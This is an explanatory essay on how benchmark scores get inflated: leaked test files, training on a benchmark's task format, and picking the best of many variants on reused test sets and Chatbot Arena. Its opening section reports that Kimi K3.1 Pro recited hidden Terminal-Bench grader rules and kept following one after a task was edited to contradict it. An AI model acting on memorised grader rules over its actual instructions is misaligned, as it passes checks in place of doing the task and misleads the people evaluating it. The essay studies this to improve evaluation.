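Base models recite multiple-choice questions and short programs from benchmarks. In agent benchmarks, the agent receives a task and a computer to do it on, and the result is usually checked by a program the agent hasn't seen. But anyone who downloads the benchmark can read that program, so it can also get into training data.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, appears to have leaked in this way into Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker described the case in a November 2026 technical report that was not peer-reviewed. According to a summary by Qin and colleagues, the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict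 one of these rules, the new model kept following the old rule. This is the strongest evidence of a leak, because a model that had only guessed a sensible requirement should have dropped it when the task ruled it out.

Qin and colleagues repeated the probes with one attempt per task. When solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro wrote out at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. In a task that asks for a four-part chorale in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges for the four voices that the hidden test checks, though the task mentions no ranges. In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, it described an extra correction as physically justified but forbidden by its instructions, though the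 task contains no such prohibition, and it submitted a number that the hidden test accepts.

An automatic judge produced these counts, and some of the cases may have innocent explanations. Harmony textbooks give the usual vocal ranges, so a model could know them without having seen the test. But textbooks were available to K3 too, and the new model was built from K3 with a large amount of further reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the release, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. So the new model probably learned the hidden rules during that later training.

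The same report gives K3.1 Pro a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. It is unknown how much of the 65.7% depends on recalled rules, because the probes count tasks on which the model stated such a rule, not tasks it passed because of one. K3.1 Pro also improved on K3 in a ranking based on real users' sessions, which have no answer key to remember, so some of the gain is likely to be genuine.

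### Leaks that researchers planted

A planted leak makes s₀ measurable, because the researcher can train a clean copy for comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, taught two small models to reason step by step from worked solutions. One version of each model saw only unrelated problems. The other also saw half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions that a stronger model had written. Some of the models then went through reinforcement learning on clean problems. The average scores on the six benchmarks were:

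| Model and stage | Clean | Contaminated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, after worked solutions | 38.41 | 47.23 | 8.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 40.53 | 45.55 | 5.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after worked solutions | 33.25 | 40.68 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after reinforcement learning | 35.37 | 41.68 | 6.31 |

Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points of inflation survived reinforcement learning in Qwen, but they compare it with a clean model that had not had reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that had, the inflation is 5.02 points. The inflation seems to shrink a little in both models, although two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so changes of a few points could be noise.

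The effect also depends on the stage of training in which the questions appear. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. When the benchmark questions appeared only in this stage and not in the worked solutions, Qwen scored no higher than its clean version and Llama scored about 2 points higher. The stage was short, so a longer one might have had a larger effect.

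Training on the same test questions raises some models' scores more than others'. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and, as a last step, trained them heavily on benchmark questions and solutions. The models' average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points. A forecaster who knew that a developer had trained on a benchmark would therefore still not know how many points to subtract.

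Godey and colleagues continued training the Gaperon models on a mixture that included the test sets of the benchmarks they used for evaluation. The models had lagged behind others of their size, and the extra training made them competitive, even on benchmarks whose test sets the researchers had left out. The quality of the text the models wrote fell moderately. Even when test sets made up 75% of the mixture, the models only moderately outperformed other open models. Some of the gain from contamination can therefore carry over to other benchmarks, perhaps because the model has practiced answering test questions. This means that a good score on a benchmark that did not leak is weak evidence that other benchmarks did not leak.

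Contamination can also fade. Wang and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues (2024), who found that the score inflation diminishes as pre-training, the long first stage, goes on. A test question in an early batch of web pages may leave hardly any trace after the model trains on trillions more words. Such fading is not a safe assumption for leaks in later stages. When Wang and colleagues gave their contaminated Qwen model more clean worked solutions, its scores kept rising. Curated exercises usually come late in training, so test items among them have less time to fade than items in web pages.

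### The limits of detection

Most detection methods look for signs that a model is unusually familiar with the test items, such as assigning them a high probability or completing a question from its first half. Neither sign is conclusive, because a question with ordinary wording may be easy to predict anyway, and the second half of a question can often be guessed from the first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids the second problem by counting only items that were entirely absent from the input, but this works only if the model will reproduce them.

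Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on models they had contaminated themselves, so they could check whether each method was right. Several methods worked fairly well directly after the contamination. Further reinforcement learning weakened most of them, though much of the inflation in benchmark scores remained. When contamination was the last step in training a reasoning model, nearly all the methods did little better than guessing. These models had also become more confident on similar questions that were not in their training data, which removed the contrast the methods depend on.

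A positive result, such as a recited test file with its typing error, can thus be close to proof, but a negative one is weak evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls such probes noisy and contested. Searching the training data directly would be better, but this is possible only where a developer publishes the data, and a search can still miss test questions. The search by Xu and colleagues, for example, misses a question if its capitalisation or wording differs even slightly from the original.

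### What this does to a series of scores

Contamination appears to vary widely between models and between benchmarks. Among models released in the same year, ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval and Hy3 reproduced 7%. ERNIE also reproduced 80% of GSM8K but none of MATH-500, though both are sets of mathematics problems with public answers. If contamination added the same number of points to every score, it would shift a trend line upwards without changing its slope, but these differences suggest that its effect is uneven.

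The share of benchmark questions that appear in training data also changes over time, but not steadily. Xu and colleagues found no GPQA questions in the older collections they searched, but found 0.9% of them in one web crawl from early 2025 and 2.0% in the next. Between the same two crawls, the share rose from 2.7% to 33.0% for SQuAD and fell from 5.5% to 0.8% for GSM8K. The number of test questions in a developer's training data can therefore depend on which month's crawl it includes.

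When test questions leak into some models' training data more than others', the difference in scores can look like progress. ERNIE scored 59% on GPQA and the other three base models scored around 50%, but ERNIE has no such lead on the questions it did not reproduce. Someone who saw only the full scores, with ERNIE's last, might conclude that the newest model had made a leap. ERNIE also has the highest score on MATH-500, where the test found no leaks, so that lead may well be real.

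Even if the same share of test questions leaks to every model, the leak can distort the trend in scores as models improve. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's questions are in every model's training data and that every model memorises the answers. A model that could solve half the questions without memorising any scores 65%, and a later one that could solve 80% scores 86%. The score rises by 21 points, but the real gain is 30.

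Correcting for this requires each model's results on the individual questions in each benchmark. Qin and colleagues could get these results because the four base models are free to download. For most frontier models, outsiders can't see the training data or test the base model, so they have only the score.

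## Training for the kind of task the benchmark uses

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the kind of task the benchmark uses, even if no test questions appear in the training data. Searching the training data for test questions would not detect this. Testing the model on unseen questions of the same kind would not detect it either, because the training raises scores on those too.

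### How practice raises a score

Answering an MMLU question correctly takes both knowledge of the subject and the ability to give the answer as one of four letters. A base model trained only on web text may contain the knowledge and still pick the wrong letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models in particular tend to pick A regardless of the question. Training on multiple-choice questions about any subject can correct this and raise the score without adding to the model's knowledge.

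Multiple choice also allows shortcuts. According to shash42's post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, test makers often invent the wrong options, so the right one can stand out as the odd one. shash42 also mentions that at least half of MMMU Pro, a test meant to require looking at images, can be answered without them. A model that has practised on enough such tests can learn these shortcuts along with the format.

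The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo added this kind of practice deliberately by putting instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, into pre-training. A model can also get this practice without anyone planning it. The developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their data mixtures by benchmark results. If a model trained on a mixture with more exam-preparation websites scores higher on MMLU, the developer keeps that mixture, and the finished model has been trained on more exam questions.

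Developers train agents through reinforcement learning in environments built like agent benchmarks, where an agent earns a reward for passing an automatic check. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. In *ProgramBench Vetted*, Vetto presents a benchmark of 50 tasks of the same kind. Vetto adds that such tasks are valuable for reinforcement learning because each has many tests, so an agent can be rewarded for partial progress. An agent trained on hundreds of these tasks would probably score better on ProgramBench, even if its training included none of the benchmark's 200 programs.

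### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this kind of practice matters with 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices from about then. (Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.) They then fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

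A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy and C is training compute, estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the amount of training text. r is the score from guessing, c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same compute.

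The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training them a little further on specialised data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is not distinguishable from zero. Older models improved a great deal, some of them from the level of guessing, while newer ones improved little. One would expect this if the lead came from earlier practice on similar tasks rather than from better use of compute.

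Models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not erase all the real differences between models. The equation explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers tried to reproduce the newer models' lead by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads were slightly larger than those of the newer models, as would be expected if some newer models had not had the practice. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Practice can therefore produce a lead about as large as that of the newer models, though this alone does not prove that it produced theirs.

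Changing the question format gives better evidence about the cause. At the time, testers usually ran ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a common-sense test) as "cloze" evaluations, which don't show the model a list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as its choice. Newer and older models scored about the same with this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored 11 to 12 points higher than the older ones. When they switched MMLU to cloze, the newer models' lead disappeared.

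| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in points | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not have noticeably more knowledge. Leaked test questions don't explain this well, since a memorised answer should help whether or not the question is multiple choice.

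The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because no change of format separates mathematical skill from knowing how to write out the answers. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of maths examples learns both. Some of the newer models' 19-point lead may have been real arithmetic skill picked up in training, which the fine-tuning may then have taught the older models.

### A trend line through both periods

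When developers start training for a benchmark's format, a straight line fitted to scores from before and after the change includes the gain from that training in its estimate of yearly progress. Suppose the best score would rise by 6 points a year without the training, from 40% in the first year to 58% in the fourth. If the training starts after the second year and adds 7 points to each later score, the actual scores are 40%, 46%, 59% and 65%. The best-fitting line rises by 8.8 points a year and predicts 74.5% for the fifth year. The fifth-year score would be 64% without the training, and 71% if the training still adds 7 points. For the forecast to be correct, the gain from training would have to grow to 10.5 points.

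Adding a term like θN to the fit would recover the true 6 points a year in this example. But the forecaster has to know when the practice began, and the term would also include any real improvement that happened at the same time.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimated how much training for the benchmark task had exaggerated progress per unit of compute. They plotted the best score at each level of compute, for the older models alone and for all models, and measured the area between the two curves. Giving every model the same fine-tuning reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Models still got better as developers used more compute, and they also got cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for instance, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters and took a similar amount of compute to train.

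Forecasts based on release dates extrapolate from past improvements in methods, but on these two benchmarks, much of the apparent improvement was better preparation for the type of task. A developer can start preparing models for multiple choice only once. Scores can jump in a similar way when developers start preparing models for new kinds of benchmark, such as those for agents.

### The same preparation for every model

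Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, so they propose training every model on it. They compare this to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners used to thin air had an advantage and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude. Before running the benchmark, the tester fine-tunes every model on practice data for the task, excluding the test items, and uses enough data to even out differences in the models' earlier preparation. The data do not have to resemble the test questions closely, since the practice questions for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

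Giving models the same fine-tuning can overturn a comparison between them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better for its compute than Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model, whatever its size, scored no better than guessing. Qwen 1.5's pre-training included instruction data, while Pythia's probably included very little. After the same fine-tuning, all three families had much the same relationship between compute and score.

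Training on the kind of task a benchmark uses can also make scores easier to extrapolate. Older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until training compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat guessing at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less. A linear fit of accuracy against log compute had an R² of 0.63 before this practice and 0.95 after it. Part of the flat stretch at the bottom of the curve, where forecasts are least reliable, therefore came from models that could not yet handle the format. A developer could use small models to predict a large one's score if all of them get the same practice.

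The method needs access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which the developers of most leading models keep private. It also needs suitable practice data. Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, but preparing an agent for long coding tasks would take hundreds of working environments and far more compute.

The main results come from small and medium-sized base models on two benchmarks that were prominent between 2022 and 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings for 36 instruction and chat models and for five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The harder benchmarks are still question-and-answer tests, so the size of the effect on today's agents is an open question.

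Testing after fine-tuning also measures what a model could do with preparation, which may differ from what it does as shipped. This is the right measure for a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own use. But most people use models as shipped, and a model whose developer didn't train it for this kind of task would do better on the test than it does for them.

### Altered coding tasks

Outsiders can test a finished model without its weights by slightly changing the benchmark's tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, based on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks from the company Datacurve. Shi's *DeepSWE* (2026) explains that the tasks are original and have no published solutions for an agent to look up. Developers still have a reason to train models for these tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a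 firm whose model rankings are widely quoted, has replaced an older coding benchmark with DeepSWE in two of its indices.

Lo and Lo took 89 of the tasks, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One kind of change, for example, is to require lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. A replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two models on both versions:

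| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The models had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. If every attempt is independent, the standard error of each drop is about 4 points, so the drops are probably not luck. (Attempts at the same task are not really independent, so this is only a rough figure.)

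The altered tasks might be harder than the originals. An agent that reads the instructions should have no trouble using a lowercase filename, but different starting code could require more work, and a mistake in the rewritten tests could fail a correct solution. Agents could also overlook the extra requirement. If DeepSeek did so 15% of the time and otherwise did as well as before, its score would fall from 75.8% to about 64%, which would account for most of the actual drop. Shi's talk lists missed requirements among the faults that agents show on the original tasks, so an agent could make this mistake without having practised for DeepSWE.

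Harder tasks would lower every model's score, whereas practice on the originals should make some models' scores fall further than others. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 6, so the replication provides no evidence of such a pattern. Testing a model released before DeepSWE, such as GPT-5.5, would help. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70% at the benchmark's launch, before developers could practise on it. If its score also fell by about 15 points on the altered tasks, greater difficulty would explain the drops, but if it barely fell, practice on the originals would be the better explanation. Timing human engineers on both versions would be another way to check whether the altered tasks are harder.

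Comparing scores on different benchmarks is less informative than altering one benchmark, as MaxxBench does while keeping most of each task the same. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests. But a weaker model can score zero on a harder test without any tuning on the easier one.

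The results for the two models are therefore weak evidence of fitting to particular tasks. The suspicion is stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its output also included hidden test rules from another benchmark. Even so, its 68.0% on the altered tasks is far above the 24% that an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, scored on DeepSWE at launch. The two scores come from different test runs and sets of tasks, but the gap is so large that memory of the original tasks is unlikely to explain most of it. Broader training on long coding tasks might explain it, and MaxxBench could not detect that because the altered tasks are still long coding tasks.

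### When practice is real skill

If users need the kind of task a benchmark uses, training on it makes a model more useful to them, and there is no reason to subtract the gain from its score. Similarly, a driving school that teaches to the test still produces people who can drive if the test requires them to drive. On this view, the problem is benchmarks that use tasks nobody needs.

The argument is right when the practice improved something that the user's work also requires. It fails for the multiple-choice results, because few people give a model four options and ask for a letter. It is more plausible for GSM8K, since anyone who needs a calculation benefits from a model that works through the steps correctly. For coding, it depends on how far the practice carries over to other tasks. The small models that Shibaev and colleagues tested gained little or nothing on other coding tasks from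 SWE-bench-style training.

shash42 suggests a useful way to think about this. Imagine that a developer trains a model on examples similar to a benchmark until it scores 90%, and ask what the model would still be unable to do. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and a single H100 processor to improve small language models, and people take it as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. According to shash42, a large part of doing well is finding a recent strong model whose published reasoning the small ones can imitate, and the two best models on the benchmark do this in most runs. An agent that has practised this is more useful to a company that wants a cheap copy of a larger model's abilities. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will improve the strongest models learns little from its score, because those have no stronger model to imitate.

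## Choosing the best result on a reused test set

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without training it for the benchmark, by testing several versions and releasing the one that scores highest. Part of the winner's score is luck, and that part disappears when someone tests the model on new questions.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, and each would answer exactly 80% of all questions of the benchmark's kind correctly. On a test of 500 questions the standard error is 1.8 points, so some variants will score 78% and others 82%. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 82.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. Each further variant adds less:

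| Variants tried | Average inflation in points, independent errors | Average inflation in points, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The last column is more realistic, because variants of one model tend to miss the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to suit the whole family, all ten scores rise together, and choosing the highest adds no further inflation. The inflation from selection depends only on the part of the error that differs between variants, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the standard error, where ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the inflation.

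In practice, variants also differ in ability, so the highest score reflects some real skill as well as luck. If the variants' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of ten would score about 3.9 points above the family's average, and half of that lead would come from real differences in ability.

Outsiders know neither how many variants a developer tried nor how correlated they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stops being statistically significant. The answer depends heavily on the correlation, which is easy to get wrong. For five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, they found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from MMLU and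 GSM8K. For the average of the two benchmark scores, which is the kind of number a leaderboard ranks, it was only 0.46. GSM8K has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its score is noisier and accounts for about 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the variants agree less on GSM8K. In the example of ten variants, a correlation of 0.90 would mean 0.9 points of inflation, and 0.46 would mean 2.0 points. (When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the average rose to 0.92, so even the right kind of score does not settle the figure.)

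They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead would not be statistically significant even if its developer had tried only one variant. Hidden selection hardly matters for those pairs, because even without it their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

### When each try depends on the last

If a developer fixes all the variants before seeing any results, even a long list of them does limited damage. For k fixed models and n independent questions, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

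2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% gives a largest error of √(ln(40k) / 2n), which scales as √((log k)/n). With 500 questions, the largest error is 7.7 points for 10 models and 10.3 points for 1,000. These figures are higher than those in the table because they are worst-case limits, while the table gives averages.

In practice people look at one result before they decide what to try next, and then the formula no longer holds. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a competition in which competitors see their scores but not the answers. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, a competitor submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and finally submits the majority answer among them to each question. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The vote scores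 about 60% after 100 random lists and about 71% after 500, though it is right only half the time on any other questions. The best single list would score only 56% or 57% on the test.

The error from this attack grows like the square root of k/n, where k is the number of tries and n is the number of test examples. Because this formula has no logarithm, a hundred times as many tries can make the error ten times as large, until the score nears its maximum.

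This can happen even when nobody is attacking the test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and gave them random labels. They used half of the examples for training and half as a holdout, which is data kept aside for checking. Then, as a careful analyst might, they kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although the true accuracy of any classifier on random labels is 50%. They had used the holdout to choose the features, so it no longer provided an independent check.

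### Two ways to protect a test set

Both papers propose a remedy, and both remedies work by telling the competitor less. Dwork and colleagues call theirs the reusable holdout. Their main version of it, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst builds a model on the training set and submits it to an organiser, who keeps the holdout hidden.
2. The organiser calculates the model's accuracy on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus a little random noise.
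3. If the difference is below the threshold, the organiser reports the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the difference is above it, the organiser reports the holdout accuracy with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

An analyst whose models rarely overfit can check a very large number of them, because each successful check gives the analyst almost no information about the holdout. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment on random data with Thresholdout, they no longer got the false 63% accuracy.

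The Ladder is a method for competition leaderboards:

1. The organiser records the best score published so far for each competitor.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the recorded score by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old score again.

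With a step of 1 point and a recorded score of 80%, a submission scoring 80.6% leaves the leaderboard at 80%, and one scoring 81.4% moves it to 81%. Competitors never see the small differences that the voting attack depends on. They also can't get more than about a hundred improvements, however often they submit. The worst-case error grows like the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so the number of submissions matters far less than under the usual system.

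A second version of the Ladder has no fixed step and instead requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt tested it against the attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The Ladder's score showed only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard's bias grew rapidly with the number of submissions. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten changed, so the protection had little effect on honest competitors.

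*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a way to overfit the Ladder severely when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A bigger problem for language models is that both methods require an organiser who keeps the answers hidden. A developer who has downloaded MMLU can score a thousand variants in private and look at every mistake.

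### Ten years of reuse on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The theory describes only the worst case, so researchers looked for evidence of what happens in practice. They turned to image recognition, where researchers had been tuning on the same test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They took the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

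| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new images. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: the adaptivity gap (from fitting to the old test items), the distribution gap (from a difference in the kind of images) and sampling error. Sampling error was at most about 1 point for the new ImageNet set, far too small to explain the drop.

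Comparing many models' scores can help separate the other two parts, which is impossible with one model's scores. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so if adaptivity had caused the drops, later models should have lost more and the order should have changed. The order hardly changed: on ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, while AlexNet was 64th on both test sets. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

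The models' ranking is better evidence than the slopes, because changing the scale changes the slopes but not the ranking. On the logit scale, the best CIFAR-10 model lost 1.06 and the earlier random-features model lost only 0.78, so the best model no longer looks more robust. A model whose advantage came only from fitting the old test set would not have kept its rank on the new one.

### Kaggle's public and private rankings

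Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison because the public and private items come from the same dataset, so any difference in difficulty is due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private rankings in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, reports that public and private scores generally move together, but with considerable variance.

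Competitors can still overfit by tuning to raise their public scores. In a Higgs boson data contest with close to 2,000 participants, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to overfitting, since the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Several things probably limited overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Competing models also resemble each other. The top 50 submissions in the photo-quality contest tended to fail on the same items, so their scores differed less by chance. Test sets were often large, which also reduces the effect of chance. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the best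 of ten equally good models with independent errors scores only 0.6 points too high on average. Finally, Kaggle limits how often people can submit and decides the result on other data, so overfitting the public score doesn't help them win.

### Why language models may be different

Much of this does not hold for language models. Some of their benchmarks are tiny. If ten variants each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 11 points too high on a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The developer also has the answers, can run the test any number of times and usually faces no private ranking at the end. Automated search, as in Gallego's experiment, can try far more candidates than a person would.

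The training data matter even more. ImageNet classifiers learned from a fixed training set, separate from the test images, so researchers' knowledge of the test could affect a model only through their choices. The web text used to train a language model may include the test questions and answers. ImageNet competitors also mostly shared the same training data, so no model had a large advantage of this kind, whereas language-model developers each assemble their own, and some models may benefit more than others. The image and Kaggle results are good evidence that ordinary selection did little harm in those fields, but newly written private tests are needed to check whether language models perform as well as their public scores suggest.

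### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena in their forecasts. The site has no fixed list of questions to memorise, but a company can still test many variants there and publish only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons between January and March 2025. They found no private variants from academic laboratories, 10 from Google, and 27 from Meta just before it released Llama 4.

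To see how much this helps, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points to each side, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise, but a developer can exploit it by keeping the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap could be a real difference in quality.

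Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but their figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the simulation in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the result depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ, which it calls an arbitrary choice, and it puts the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

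Both sides' figures are consistent with the same calculation. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The two identical copies had standard errors of about 11, which would make the gain about 24 points. More votes per variant reduce the standard error, and therefore the gain from choosing the highest score.

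LMArena also argues that the bias fades after release, because new users keep voting. This is a real advantage over a fixed benchmark, where a variant that got lucky on the 500 questions keeps its inflated score. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. But fresh votes do not remove every kind of tuning gain. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better with the site's voters. If a company picks the variant with the most pleasing layout, new voters will like it as much as the old ones did, and its rating will stay high whether or not its answers are more useful elsewhere.

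### Who gets the data

Testing on the Arena also gives a company users' questions, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In January 2025, users repeated word for word 7.3% of the questions asked in December 2024.

The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another language model as the judge:

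| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but MMLU scores did not improve. This is training on the test task, with the added problem that some companies get much more practice material than others. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a static test without human voters, so it cannot show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation across models does not guarantee that a gain from this training would carry over to the Arena. An advantage on the Arena is plausible given the experiment, but its size is unknown.

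The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and LMArena is defending its product. But the statistical effect does not depend on who is right, because a company that chooses the best of 27 variants benefits more from chance than one that chooses the best of two, even if both had the same permission.

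### Which results a developer publishes

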